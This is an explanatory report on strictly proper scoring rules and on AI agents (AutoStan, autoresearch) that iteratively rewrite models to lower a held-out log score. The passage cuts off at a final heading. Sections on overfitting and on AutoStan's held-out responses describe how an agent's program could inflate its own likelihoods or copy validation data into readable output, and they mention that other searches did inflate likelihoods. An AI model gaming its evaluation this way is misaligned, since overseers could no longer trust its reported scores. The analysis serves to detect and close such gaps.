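# The held-out log score as the only feedback for automated model improvement

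## Scoring rules and what strict propriety guarantees

Automated model improvement is a search in which a program repeatedly changes a statistical or machine-learning model to improve its predictions. In each round, the program proposes a change, fits the changed model to one part of the data, and scores the model's predictions on another part that was not used in the fitting. It keeps the change if the score beats the best so far and reverts it otherwise. The program can be a short script that tries settings at random, but it is now usually an AI agent, a language model that writes and runs code.

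In its simplest form, the search receives only one number from each round. Any change that lowers the number counts as progress, even one that no statistician would accept, and a search of several hundred rounds has plenty of chances to find such changes. The choice of number therefore matters a good deal. Many searches use the log score, defined below, because it is strictly proper, which means that on average over new data, no forecast scores better than the true probabilities. This guarantee is narrower than it sounds, and by itself it does not protect against overfitting.

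Practitioners divide the data into up to three parts. They fit the model to the training set. In every round, they score it on the validation set and return that score to the searcher. They use the test set only after the search has ended, to compute a final score. Validation and test data are both held out, since the model is fitted to neither. Authors use these names inconsistently, and a paper's "test set" may have supplied feedback hundreds of times. This report calls any set whose scores went back to the search a validation set.

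### Proper and strictly proper scores

A scoring rule is a function that takes a probability forecast and the outcome that occurred, and returns a number. In this report, lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) use the same convention in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, and remark that "loss function" would be the more fitting name. Some older papers use the opposite sign.

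The idea came from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried about forecasters "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to work out the weather. He proposed that forecasters state a probability for each possible class of weather. The score for one occasion is the sum of squared differences between those probabilities and the outcome, where the class that occurred counts as 1 and every other class as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that is certain but wrong scores 2.

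Under Brier's score, where lower is better, certainty helps only a forecaster with the skill to justify it. In his example, it rained on three of ten occasions. A forecaster who says "30 per cent" every time averages 0.42. One who says "no rain" with certainty every time is right on seven occasions but averages 0.60, because each of the three misses scores the maximum of 2 points. The Weather Bureau's actual forecasts averaged 0.19 because they gave high probabilities of rain on the right days.

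The general definition needs a little notation. Let g be the true distribution of the outcome, f the forecast, and S(f, g) the expected score of f when outcomes come from g. A scoring rule is proper if

S(g, g) ≤ S(f, g) for every f and g,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when f = g. Under a proper rule the truth is never beaten on average. Under a strictly proper rule nothing else even ties with it. Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of the condition to John McCarthy in 1956, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, a technical report that became the standard journal article on the subject in 2007, trace the general idea back to I. J. Good's "Rational decisions" of 1952.

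Leonard Savage's 1971 paper on eliciting personal probabilities gave the condition a geometric form, which is easiest to see for a yes-or-no event when lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score of a fixed forecast p is q times its score if the event happens plus (1 − q) times its score if it does not. This is a straight line in q. A second curve shows the expected score of a forecaster who always states the true q. If the rule is proper, the line for p touches this curve at q = p and lies on or above it everywhere else, so the curve must be concave, meaning that it bends downwards at both ends. If the curve also has no straight stretches, each line touches it only once and the rule is strictly proper. Conversely, Gneiting and Raftery prove that, under mild regularity conditions, every strictly concave curve yields a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely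 many such rules. The true probability gets the best expected score under all of them, but they can rank imperfect forecasts differently.

### The log score

The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to what happened:

S(f, y) = −log f(y).

Good proposed the log score in 1952. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. When an event happens that the forecast gave probability 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 nats. The penalty rises to 4.61 nats for a probability of 0.01 and is infinite for a probability of 0. The average penalty over held-out points is the negative log predictive density (NLPD).

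For continuous outcomes, the score depends on the unit of measurement. Recording lengths in centimetres instead of metres divides every density by 100 and adds 4.61 nats to every model's score. Differences between models stay the same, so only the differences are meaningful, and only when the models are scored on the same points. Gneiting and Raftery warn that weather is easier to predict in some places and seasons than in others, so comparing forecasters across different sets of situations confuses their skill with the difficulty of the task.

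The log score is common in practice for two reasons. First, choosing parameters to minimise the average log score on the training data is maximum likelihood, the most widely used method of estimation in statistics, so the score is usually already available. Second, the rule is local, meaning that it uses only the probability of the outcome that occurred, whereas the Brier score also uses the probabilities of all the other outcomes. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that no other proper rule is local, up to rescaling and terms that do not depend on the forecast. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* why locality matters for text. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10^450 possible texts of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over. The log score of a text avoids that sum because it is the total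 of the log scores of its tokens, each predicted from the ones before. The usual training loss of a language model is a log score, and bits per byte is the same quantity in other units.

### Why the truth has the lowest expected log score

The proof takes three steps. Start from the expected log score of a forecast density f when the truth has density g:

S(f, g) = −∫ g(y) log f(y) dy.

Add and subtract log g(y) under the integral, and the expression splits in two:

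S(f, g) = −∫ g(y) log g(y) dy + ∫ g(y) log [g(y)/f(y)] dy.

The first term, H(g), is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the outcome is and does not depend on the forecast. The second term, KL(g‖f), is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model.

It remains to show that the divergence is never negative. For any positive number x, log x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Putting x = f(y)/g(y) gives

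−KL(g‖f) = ∫ g log (f/g) ≤ ∫ g (f/g − 1) = ∫ f − ∫ g ≤ 1 − 1 = 0,

where the integrals run over the outcomes that can occur under g. Equality requires f = g at practically every such point. So the expected log score is a floor that no forecast can lower, plus a penalty that vanishes only for the truth.

The last line of the argument requires f to integrate to one. If a model reports a "density" that integrates to 3, the bound falls by log 3, and the model can score up to 1.10 nats below the floor without predicting any better. The outcomes must also be of the kind the density describes. Gneiting and Raftery mention a forecasting challenge in Southampton in April 2005, where the log score encouraged entrants to put very high, narrow spikes of density on particular target values. If the targets can take only certain values, a forecaster can place one per cent of the probability in a spike on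 one of them and, by narrowing the spike, make the score as low as they like whenever the target takes that value. The forecast still integrates to one. Requiring forecasters to state probabilities for the discrete values themselves prevents this.

The derivation also applies to models that predict an outcome y from inputs x, such as regressions. Waghmare and Ziegel state the general result that a rule is strictly proper exactly when the expected score is lowest only for a model that gives the true distribution of y at almost every x. Usually no candidate is fully correct, and the lowest population score (the average score over unlimited new data from the same source) then belongs to the candidate with the smallest divergence from the truth, averaged over the inputs. A model that predicts well at common inputs can therefore score best even if it predicts poorly at rare ones.

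### A worked example

Suppose that the truth is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that three forecasters all have the right mean but state standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2. For a stated standard deviation σ the expected log score is

½ log 2π + log σ + 1/(2σ²).

The table sets it beside two other scores: the squared error of the forecast mean, and that squared error plus the forecast's own variance.

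| Stated standard deviation | Expected log score (nats) | Excess over the truth | Expected squared error of the mean | Squared error plus stated variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.23 | 0.81 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.74 | 0.32 | 1 | 5 |

The log score is lowest for the correct forecast. It also penalises overconfidence more than excessive caution, because 1/(2σ²) grows rapidly as σ shrinks, while log σ grows slowly as σ increases. Squared error is the same for all three forecasts. It is proper but not strictly proper, and *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment* (Lindgren, 2026) shows that its expected value depends on the forecast only through its mean. A search that used squared error would therefore get no feedback on the spread. Classification accuracy has a similar gap, since it gives the same credit to forecasts of 51 and 99 per cent for the correct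 class.

The score in the last column, squared error plus forecast variance, rewards overconfidence. Its expected value here is 1 + σ², so a forecaster does best by claiming no uncertainty at all. Statisticians have proposed this sum as a criterion for choosing models, and the variance term looks like a sensible penalty for vagueness, but Gneiting and Raftery, and also Lindgren, use the score as an example of an improper rule.

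Gneiting and Raftery also show the problem with improper scores on real forecasts. They took 16,015 records of sea-level pressure in the Pacific Northwest from the first half of 2000, each with the predictions of five runs of a weather model. The spread of the five runs was too small: the typical error of their mean was 3.30 millibars, against a typical spread of 2.13. Gneiting and Raftery turned each set of runs into a normal forecast, multiplied the spread by a factor r, and looked for the r with the best average score. Under the log score, the best r was 2.41, which correctly widens the forecasts. Under the "linear score", which is the density at the observed value without the logarithm, it was 0.05. Under another improper score, the probability that the forecast put within one millibar of the observation, it was 0.02, and meteorologists had used that score to assess real forecasts. An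 automated search on either improper score would have produced forecasts with almost no uncertainty and recorded them as improvements. Overfitting cannot explain these results, because only one number was tuned, on 16,015 records.

### What held-out data adds

Propriety removes the reward for false confidence and for hedging, but not the reward for memorising the training data. People often confuse protection against misstated confidence with protection against memorisation, perhaps because good practice usually provides both.

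The average score on a finite set of points is an expected score with the set's own distribution in place of the true one. Strict propriety still holds, but the forecast with the best average is the one that reproduces the set, including its accidents. Suppose that the true chance of rain on each of Brier's ten days had been 20 per cent and that it rained three times by luck. A forecaster who knew the truth and said "20 per cent" every time would average 0.44, while one who copied the sample and said "30 per cent" would average 0.42, a lower and therefore better score. With continuous outcomes, a flexible model can lower its training log score indefinitely by placing ever narrower spikes of probability density on the training points.

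Lindgren demonstrates the same thing with a simulation in which the mean and spread of y both change with x. Lindgren fits a model of exactly the right form to 20 points. The notes report Dawid-Sebastiani scores, which for normal forecasts equal twice the log score minus 1.84, so they convert easily to nats. On the 20 training points, the fitted model averages 1.39, which beats the oracle score of 1.42, the score that the true distribution gets on the same points. On 2,000 new points the order reverses, and the fitted model averages 1.67 while the true distribution averages 1.46. A cruder model with a constant mean and spread averages 1.53 on the training points and 4.09 on the new ones.

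The training inputs lie between 0 and 1, but the test inputs run from −0.5 to 1.5, so about half of the test points fall outside the training range. Part of the deterioration is therefore due to extrapolation rather than memorisation. A held-out score measures performance on the distribution the held-out points come from, and it is easy to change that distribution by accident.

Held-out points help because the fitted model cannot have adapted to their chance features. For a candidate chosen without reference to them, the average score on these points is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's population score. But as with any finite set, the forecast with the lowest possible score on a validation set is the one that reproduces it. Even if the searcher never sees the points, each returned score reveals something about them, and each decision to keep or revert a change passes some of that information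 into the model. The winner's measured score then overstates its quality, by an amount known as selection-induced bias. Neither propriety nor the original separation of the data prevents this bias. Adaptive reuse, in which earlier scores on a set shape the candidates later scored on it, can make it worse. How much harm this does in practice is an empirical question, and the direct way to answer it is to score the winner on a test set that the search never used.

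### Sampling error

Even a single, honestly chosen candidate gets a noisy score. For the correct normal model in the example, the log score of one point is 0.92 + z²/2, where z is a standard normal draw. Since z² has variance 2, the score has variance 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.71 nats. The mean over 200 independent points has a standard error of 0.71/√200, or about 0.05. The correct model's population score is 1.42, so its mean score on a held-out set of that size will usually fall between 1.32 and 1.52.

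A set of 200 points will often reveal differences as large as those reported in Procházka (2026). *Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* compares two ways of training the last layer of a neural network: a standard Bayesian method, which leaves uneven noise out of the forecast's spread, and training directly on the predictive log score. Direct training typically gained tenths of a nat per point where the size of the noise varied with the input, and between a few nats and a few tens of nats for counts more variable than the Poisson distribution allows. Late in a search, though, the candidates are often near-copies of one another and the improvements are much smaller.

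Comparing the candidates point by point removes much of the noise, because both are scored on the same outcomes, and an outcome that is unlikely under one model is usually unlikely under the other. Lindgren recommends computing the difference in score at each point and estimating the standard error from those differences. For example, a rival to the correct forecast might have the right standard deviation but a mean of 0.1 instead of 0. Its population score would be worse by 0.005 nats. The difference at a single point has a standard deviation of 0.1, so over 200 points its standard error is about 0.007, roughly a seventh of the standard error of either score alone.

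Even so, the standard error of 0.007 is larger than the true difference of 0.005, and on a held-out set of 200 points the worse model would score better about 24 per cent of the time. It takes about 1,600 points for the true difference to equal two standard errors. If each model had its own separate held-out sample, the same precision would take around 160,000 points per model. A search that keeps every change that lowers the score, however slightly, will therefore keep a fair number of changes that make the model worse. Pairing also helps less when the models are very different. For the forecasts with standard deviations 0.5 and 1, the difference at one point has a standard deviation of 2.1 nats, although the gap of 0.81 is large enough to detect anyway.

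The standard error is itself an estimate and can mislead. Sivula, Magnusson and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison*, studied the case where each observation in turn is held out and predicted by a model fitted to the rest. They found that the usual standard error is often too small, and is least trustworthy when the models make similar predictions, when the data contain outliers that don't fit the models, or when there are few observations. Part of this problem is specific to cross-validation, where each point also helps to fit the models that predict the others. With a separate held-out set and a fixed model, the individual scores are independent, and the ordinary formula is valid as long as their variance is finite. In a small sample, the error in the average score can still be far from normally distributed. A few points to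 which a model gave almost no probability can dominate its average log score, and in Lindgren's simulation a few observations accounted for most of the crude model's penalty.

A lower held-out log score is good evidence of a better model under four conditions. The score has to be computed from a density that integrates to one over all possible outcomes, or from probabilities that sum to one if the outcomes are discrete. The held-out sample has to be large enough to detect the differences in score being compared. The searcher has to have chosen the candidate independently of the held-out points, and this fails once earlier scores on those points have guided the search. The held-out data have to come from the distribution where the model's predictions will matter.

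## AutoStan: an agent that rewrites Bayesian models to lower a held-out score

One small search, *AutoStan* (Dürr, 2026), has records complete enough to check all four conditions. Dürr let a coding agent rewrite Bayesian models and judged each version by its NLPD on held-out data. He adapted the idea from autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's agent for improving the code that trains a language model.

The agent writes its models in Stan, a programming language for statistical models. A Bayesian model has a prior distribution for its unknown parameters and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data for each setting of those parameters. The prior, the likelihood and the training data determine a posterior distribution over the parameters. Stan draws samples from the posterior by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits parameter values in proportion to their posterior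 probability.

### The loop

Dürr used Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent, with Sonnet 4.6. The agent received 56 lines of general instructions and a short description of the dataset. In each round it edited the model file and ran an evaluation script, which fitted the model with four MCMC chains and printed the NLPD and some sampling diagnostics. The agent then kept the change or reverted it. It stopped after three rounds in a row without improvement, or after 20 rounds in total. All six published runs ended under the three-round rule, after 4 to 15 models.

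The script computes the score as

NLPD = −(1/N) Σₙ log [ (1/S) Σₛ p(yₙ | θ⁽ˢ⁾) ],

where N is the number of held-out points and θ⁽¹⁾, …, θ⁽ˢ⁾ are the S posterior draws. For each point, it averages the density over the draws and only then takes the logarithm. That average is the model's actual forecast, and it integrates to one whenever the density for each draw does. Most runs used 1,000 draws per chain. For the largest regression Dürr used 30,000 to reduce simulation noise in the score, and a single round could take 50 minutes on a laptop.

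File permissions let the agent run the evaluation script but not read it, and blocked all access to the held-out data files and the code that had generated the data. The held-out data served as a validation set, although Dürr calls them a test set. None of the runs had a separate test set.

Dürr calls NLPD the "sole reward" but concludes that the sampler's diagnostics are also essential. These statements are compatible if the score determines which models are kept and the diagnostics help the agent decide what to try next. In the records, the agent kept every change that lowered the score and reverted every change that raised it, which fits this reading.

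The two main diagnostics are R-hat and the number of divergent transitions. R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 if all the chains have settled on the same distribution. The Stan developers advise trusting the draws fully only if R-hat is below 1.01. A divergent transition is a step at which the sampler's numerical simulation breaks down, often because the posterior is too sharply curved for the step size. *Divergent transitions*, a primer on the Stan user forum, warns that it isn't safe to ignore even a few of them. When the diagnostics are bad, the NLPD still measures the forecast from those draws, but that forecast may differ from the one the written model implies.

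### A regression with outliers

Dürr's main example has 500 training points and 200 validation points, each with one input x and one response y. The true mean of y is 2 sin(1.2x) + 0.3x. The standard deviation of the noise is about 0.3 over much of the range and rises to 1.1 near x = 3. Dürr shifted about 6 per cent of the training responses by 10 to 15 units to create extreme outliers. The agent was given none of this information, only columns named "predictor" and "response".

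| Round | Model | Validation NLPD (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line, normal noise | 2.159 |
| 1 | Cubic curve, Student-t noise | 1.318 |
| 2 | Sine wave plus a linear trend, Student-t noise | 1.306 |
| 5 | Noise level also varies with x | 1.285 |
| 8 | Mixture of ordinary points and outliers | 1.264 |
| 9 | Mixture with the outliers' spread fixed at 10 | 1.233 |
| 11 | More flexible noise level | 1.226 |
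| – | TabPFN | 1.250 |
| – | Oracle score | 1.144 |

The largest drop, 0.84 nats, came in round 1. Dürr attributes it to the Student-t distribution, whose heavy tails let a model accommodate outliers without widening its forecasts everywhere. But the agent also replaced the straight line with a cubic curve in that round, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. The instructions had also asked for a "deliberately simple" first model, so its score of 2.16 was easy to beat. Between the first serious attempt and the last, the score fell by about 0.09 nats.

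Most of that later gain came from the contamination mixture, which draws each response from a very wide normal distribution with probability π and from a narrow one otherwise. The agent's estimate of π was about 6 per cent, close to the true value. In round 10, the agent tried to estimate the width of the wide distribution as well, and some chains swapped the roles of the two distributions. R-hat rose to 1.52 and the NLPD to 1.35, and the agent went back to the fixed width of 10, which it had chosen by inspecting the data.

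TabPFN, the comparison method, is a neural network pretrained on synthetic tables of data. It produces a forecast distribution for a new table without further fitting. Its built-in density function returns unnormalised values, so Dürr computed a proper density from its cumulative probabilities to make the scores comparable. The agent's lead of 0.02 nats is hard to interpret because TabPFN was scored once on the 200 points, while the agent's score is the best of 15 on the same points, and this selection biases it somewhat in the agent's favour. On a smaller version of the problem, with 68 training points and 30 validation points, both methods scored 1.12.

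### Validation data without the outliers

Dürr drew the validation points from the clean process, with no outliers. A model that has correctly learned the 6 per cent contamination rate therefore assigns 6 per cent of its probability to outliers that never occur in the scored data. Its density on an ordinary point is about 0.94 times what it would otherwise be, which lowers its log score by −log 0.94, or 0.06 nats. The wide distribution adds a little density near the curve, which reduces this loss slightly.

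The best model trails the oracle by 0.08 nats, so the mismatch accounts for most of the gap. Part of the rest comes from having to estimate the parameters. By a standard large-sample approximation, fitting k parameters to n observations worsens the score by about k/(2n) nats per new point. With about ten parameters and 500 observations, that is about 0.01 nats.

The agent could have learned from its feedback that the validation set is clean, although Dürr says that it cannot reach the oracle score because it does not know this. If it had fixed π at smaller and smaller values when computing the forecast, the score would have improved each time, by up to about 0.06 nats in total, which is more than the gain from the mixture. The resulting model would forecast clean data very well but would do terribly on data like the training set. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, an outlier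 12 units from the curve adds about 288 nats to the score of a purely normal forecast at that point. If 6 per cent of the points were such outliers, they would add about 17 nats to the average score.

A clean validation set is a reasonable choice if the outliers are recording errors and the aim is to predict correct measurements. If future data will also contain outliers, the score favours the wrong model, no matter how many validation points it is averaged over.

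### Signs of overfitting

Dürr identifies two results as mild overfitting to the validation set. The first comes from a dataset of 20 groups with 40 training observations each. Each group has its own mean, and its observations vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 1. After four accepted changes, the agent's model scored 1.4014 on 200 validation points, better than the oracle score of 1.4039.

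Beating the oracle on a single 200-point validation set proves little. The noise is standard normal, as in the earlier worked example, so the oracle's long-run average is 1.419 nats, with a standard error of about 0.05 on 200 points. Both scores are well within that margin. The paired difference between them is less noisy, with a standard error of roughly 0.01. A correct model should trail the oracle by about 0.012 nats on average, because it has to estimate 20 means from 800 observations. It would therefore match or beat the oracle on something like one validation set in seven without any overfitting. The agent's first model, written before it received any feedback, already scored 1.4036.

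The accepted changes are better evidence. In round 1 the agent rewrote the model to make it easier to sample from without changing its predictions, and kept the change for a gain of 0.0001. It then gave each group its own noise level, gaining 0.0010, and switched to Student-t noise, gaining 0.0007. The true process has a single noise level and normal noise, so both additions are spurious. Simulation noise may be as large as these gains. In a smaller version of the problem, with 40 validation points, the same kind of rewrite raised the NLPD by 0.0015.

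Near the end of the run, the agent switched back to normal noise to check whether the Student-t distribution was helping. The score worsened by 0.0020, which Dürr takes as confirmation that the Student-t distribution helped. But the check used the same 200 points that had favoured the Student-t model, so it would show the same difference even if the original gain was due to chance in those points.

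Dürr's second example is clearer. He generated 15 groups, each with its own straight-line relation between x and y, and gave the agent 300 training points and 75 validation points. By round 2 the agent had a model of the correct form, which scored 1.3073 against an oracle score of 1.2627. The gap of 0.045 is about what the approximation predicts for estimating 15 intercepts and 15 slopes from 300 observations. The agent then accepted five more changes:

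- Student-t noise
- a separate noise level for each group
- a curved term for each group
- correlations between the curved terms and the other coefficients
- a bend in every line at x = 0, in place of the curves

The true process has none of these features. Together they lowered the score by 0.034 nats to 1.2738, and most of the gain came from the curves and the bend. Dürr mentions only the bend as a sign of overfitting, but five of the seven changes accepted in this run don't correspond to anything in the true process.

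A spurious feature does not always harm predictions. For example, a Student-t distribution with many degrees of freedom is almost normal, and a bend can flatten towards a straight line. Dürr knew the true process, so he could have generated thousands of new points and scored the models from rounds 2 and 10 on them, but the paper reports no such comparison. To limit the problem, he suggests cross-validation or replacing the validation set from time to time.

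### Rejected changes and the football data

Across the six runs, the agent scored 63 models. Six were first attempts, and of the rest it kept 26 and reverted 31. Dürr cites the rejections as evidence that the agent stops when it should. In the varying-slopes run, for example, it tried a second bend in the lines, which produced 15 divergent transitions, and then a bend at an estimated position, which produced 282 and an R-hat of 1.63. It rejected both changes, but they had also worsened the NLPD, by 0.010 and 0.020, so a rule based only on the score would have rejected them too.

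On the small regression, the agent rejected a curve built from sines and cosines, which resembles the true mean, because it scored 1.22 and a cubic scored 1.16. The cubic may have been the right choice for prediction. With 68 training points, four of them extreme outliers, even a model of the correct form can be estimated too poorly to forecast well. But the ranking is uncertain, since a single score on only 30 validation points has a standard error of about 0.13.

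The only real dataset covers the 2024/25 season of the Bundesliga, the top German football league. The agent fitted its models to the 207 matches in the first 23 rounds and received scores on the 99 that followed. It started with a standard model in which each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution that depends on its attack and the opponent's defence. The agent first changed the model to draw team strengths from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. This lowered the NLPD from 1.566 to 1.547. Eleven more iterations lowered it to 1.543, mainly by giving each team its own home advantage.

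The agent tried several well-known refinements without success. A negative binomial distribution, which allows more variable goal counts, worsened the score by 0.009. A single quality parameter for each team worsened it by 0.019. The Dixon-Coles correction, a standard adjustment for low-scoring matches, worsened it by 0.001, far too little to count as evidence against it. Real matches have no oracle score, so nobody can say how much more the model could have improved.

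Dürr also renamed the columns of the football data to hide its subject. The agent still inferred a sport from the 18 units, the small whole numbers and the paired structure, and wrote the same kind of model. On the hierarchical data, it wrote a nearly optimal model before it saw any score. Much of its success may therefore come from familiarity with standard problems rather than from the feedback.

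### Held-out responses inside the Stan program

The file permissions keep the agent from opening the held-out data, but the evaluation script passes the held-out responses to the agent's Stan program. The program must use them to fill a vector, `log_lik`, with the log density of each held-out point, and the script computes the NLPD from that vector. The score is valid only if the program uses the responses for nothing else and reports normalised densities. The instructions state neither requirement, and Dürr describes no automatic check of them. Other searches with this kind of interface have produced programs that inflated their own likelihoods, but none of AutoStan's published scores looks suspicious in this way.

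Dürr kept the arrangement in a follow-up tool from April 2026. According to its documentation, mirrored in Ecosyste.ms' *stan-mcp-server* (2026), the agent cannot see the held-out responses "even in principle", because they never pass through the agent or the upload service. However, the model contract still gives the responses to the agent's program, and the tool returns the location of the files where Stan stores the program's output. If the program copied the responses into its output, the agent could read them there. To close this gap, the program could return a forecast distribution for code outside the agent's control to evaluate.

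### Score alone or score plus criticism

Aki Vehtari, a statistician and Stan developer, wrote in the Stan forum thread on *AutoStan* that the results did not surprise him, given how many published case studies a language model could have learned from. He thought agents useful for exploring models faster, but said that full automation brings overfitting and a loss of explainability when a model's components are not well informed. He would want to supply more context, name components to test and see the scores of intermediate models. He added that users have to understand what agents produce, because "they do make silly things, too".

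Dürr replied that the logs contain every intermediate score. He thought the held-out NLPD might control overfitting to some degree. He agreed that explainability is harder, but said that with Stan a user can at least read the model. In the varying-slopes run, a reader of the final program would find the bend at x = 0 at once, but could not tell from the code whether the bend was real.

Vehtari said that the same problems had been obvious years earlier in the Automatic Statistician. Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues (2014), in *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models*, describe a version that models time series as sums of components such as trends and cycles and writes a report explaining each one. Its search used no held-out data. It minimised the Bayesian information criterion (BIC),

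BIC = −2 log p(D | M) + |M| log n,

where p(D | M) is the probability of the data D under the model M with its best-fitting parameters, |M| is the number of those parameters and n is the number of data points. When Lloyd and colleagues dropped the penalty term, the search overfitted. Even with the penalty, it found eight components in 400 years of solar data, and the automatic report warned that those after the fifth might be noise or artefacts of the search. The system could explain its models fluently, but it had no separate step for checking them against the data.

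Statisticians usually include such a step. In a posterior predictive check, they simulate new datasets from the fitted model and compare them with the real one. A mismatch, such as too few extreme values, suggests what to change, whereas a score only ranks the models already fitted. In *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, Li, Fox and Goodman (2024) gave this job to a second language model. The first model proposed programs. The second received their scores, along with the means and variances of their predictions, and wrote advice for the next round. The system matched expert-written models on 9 of 12 datasets. On counts of peregrine falcons in France, it chose a standard growth curve that could not reproduce an initial decline in the population, and the advice did not correct this. With the labels removed, it fitted a polynomial and did better.

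A language model that criticises can also invent faults. *CriticAL* (2024) addresses this by having the language model express each criticism as a summary statistic, then testing whether the data and the statistical model's predictions differ significantly on it. *Calibration, Not Compilation* (2026) uses predictive checks and tests of calibration to find and repair faulty programs, because a program can run and return numbers and still be badly wrong. A test of this kind might have helped in the varying-slopes run, where the 300 training points could have provided a second check on the bend.

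The most direct evidence that criticism helps comes from *AgentBayes*, by Farhang, Erickson and colleagues. One of its two agents writes code to explore the data and the fitted models, and the other turns the findings into Stan programs. On 12,573 measurements of radon in American houses, the exploring agent noticed that about 2 per cent of the records gave the floor as 9, apparently a code for a missing value. It also found that uranium levels varied within 73 of 386 counties, although each county should have had a single value. Farhang and colleagues traced this to a preprocessing error that merged counties of the same name in different states.

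Without its exploring agent, AgentBayes missed both problems, and its estimated log predictive density fell by 286 nats in total, or 0.023 per house. Performance also fell on the two other datasets tested. The experiment does not isolate the effect of criticism, because the removed agent both explores the raw data and checks the fitted models. AutoStan's agent also reads the training data and often looks for outliers and groups before it writes a model, so the score is not its only source of information. Criticism improves the list of candidates, but AgentBayes still picks the model with the highest estimated predictive density, so it can choose one with a spurious feature that raises the score.

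*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) gives criticism a larger role. Its system first predicts the result of each new experiment and uses a language model to propose new candidate models only if the error is too large. In one simulated chemical reaction, such a failure led to a new rate law that sharply reduced the prediction error. The system then chooses the next experiment to distinguish between the surviving models, so each round brings fresh data. The held-out experiments that measure its final accuracy never influence the search, a separation AutoStan lacks. The method can still settle on the wrong law. In another simulated reaction, it preferred a saturating curve to the true power law and missed the benchmark's accuracy threshold, which a rival system met.

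Murphy weights the candidates by their marginal likelihood, the probability of all the data so far averaged over the prior, or by BIC, which approximates it. But a language model that has seen the data can inflate the marginal likelihood by choosing a prior to suit them. If it narrows a uniform prior for one parameter from a width of 100 to a width of 1 around the best fit, the log marginal likelihood rises by up to 4.6 nats, while the predictions barely change. Murphy acknowledges the problem and treats the weights as approximate guides to prediction, not as calibrated probabilities that a mechanism is true. AutoStan's agent also tightened its priors after looking at the data, in round 4 of the hierarchical run. This improved the held-out score by only 0.0004 nats, because a narrower prior improves that score only if it leads to better predictions of the held-out points.

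## Autoresearch: an agent that rewrites training code to lower bits per byte

AutoStan borrowed its loop from autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released in March 2026. Karpathy retested the autoresearch agent's changes on a larger language model, a test that AutoStan's gains never had.

### The loop

*autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) has only three files that matter. The agent may not edit the first, which prepares the data, trains the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and computes the validation score. It may change anything in the second, which contains the model, the optimiser and the training loop. The third is a page of plain-English instructions that the human edits.

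In each round, the agent edits the training file, trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and keeps or reverts the change based only on validation bits per byte. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 a night. The agent has instructions to continue until someone interrupts it, whereas AutoStan stopped after three failures in a row.

Under the five-minute limit, a change can lower the score by helping the model learn more from each token or by making the code faster, so that the model trains on more tokens. The limit also makes any two runs on the same machine comparable, whatever the agent changed. Karpathy accepts that results from different machines are not comparable.

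### From loss per token to bits per byte

Suppose that a validation text has T tokens, that the model's average log score is L nats per token, and that a token covers b bytes on average. The log scores of successive tokens add up, so the whole text scores TL nats. One bit is ln 2, or 0.693, nats, which makes the total TL/ln 2 bits. The text is Tb bytes long. Dividing the bits by the bytes cancels T:

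bits per byte = L / (b ln 2).

Dividing by b matters when models use different vocabularies. A model with a large vocabulary predicts longer tokens, and each is harder to guess than a single letter. The invented figures below show how misleading it can be to compare models by their loss per token.

| Vocabulary size | Bytes per token | Loss per token (nats) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (single bytes) | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.10 |
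| 8,192 | 4.0 | 2.77 | 1.00 |
| 32,768 | 4.6 | 3.12 | 0.98 |

Loss per token puts the three models in exactly the wrong order. If a search could edit the vocabulary and received only loss per token as feedback, it would soon favor short tokens because they are easy to predict. Bits per byte removes that reward because the text has the same number of bytes for every model. It also measures compression. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a model that scores 1.00 could in principle be used to store the same text in an eighth of the space.

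Comparing tokenizers by bits per byte is very slightly unfair to some of them. Most texts can be split into tokens in more than one way, but the score counts only the probability of the split that the tokenizer produces, so it slightly overstates the bits. This makes no difference in the default set-up, because the agent cannot edit the file that contains the tokenizer. With b fixed, lowering bits per byte is the same task as lowering the log score per token. The independence from vocabulary mainly helps people who change the tokenizer themselves, as Karpathy suggests they do on smaller computers.

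### The overnight run and the two-day run

In one logged session of 126 experiments, the validation score fell 2.8 per cent, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. On geometric average, the final model gave each byte of the validation text a probability about 2 per cent higher than the first model did. The session lasted 10.5 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, according to the newsletter writer adlrocha in *Auto-research*.

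Some of that gain came from an earlier session, whose best changes the agent applied first: half the batch size, a ninth layer, a different attention pattern and a different setting for how the model encodes word positions. It then spent most of the night on weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero during training, and on the scale of the initial parameters. adlrocha was most struck by a discovery about the value embeddings, a set of parameters that skilled programmers had left without weight decay for months.

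In a separate, longer run, Karpathy let a private version work on a 12-layer model for two days. The agent ran about 700 experiments and kept about 20, according to Fortune (2026).

### Transfer to a deeper model

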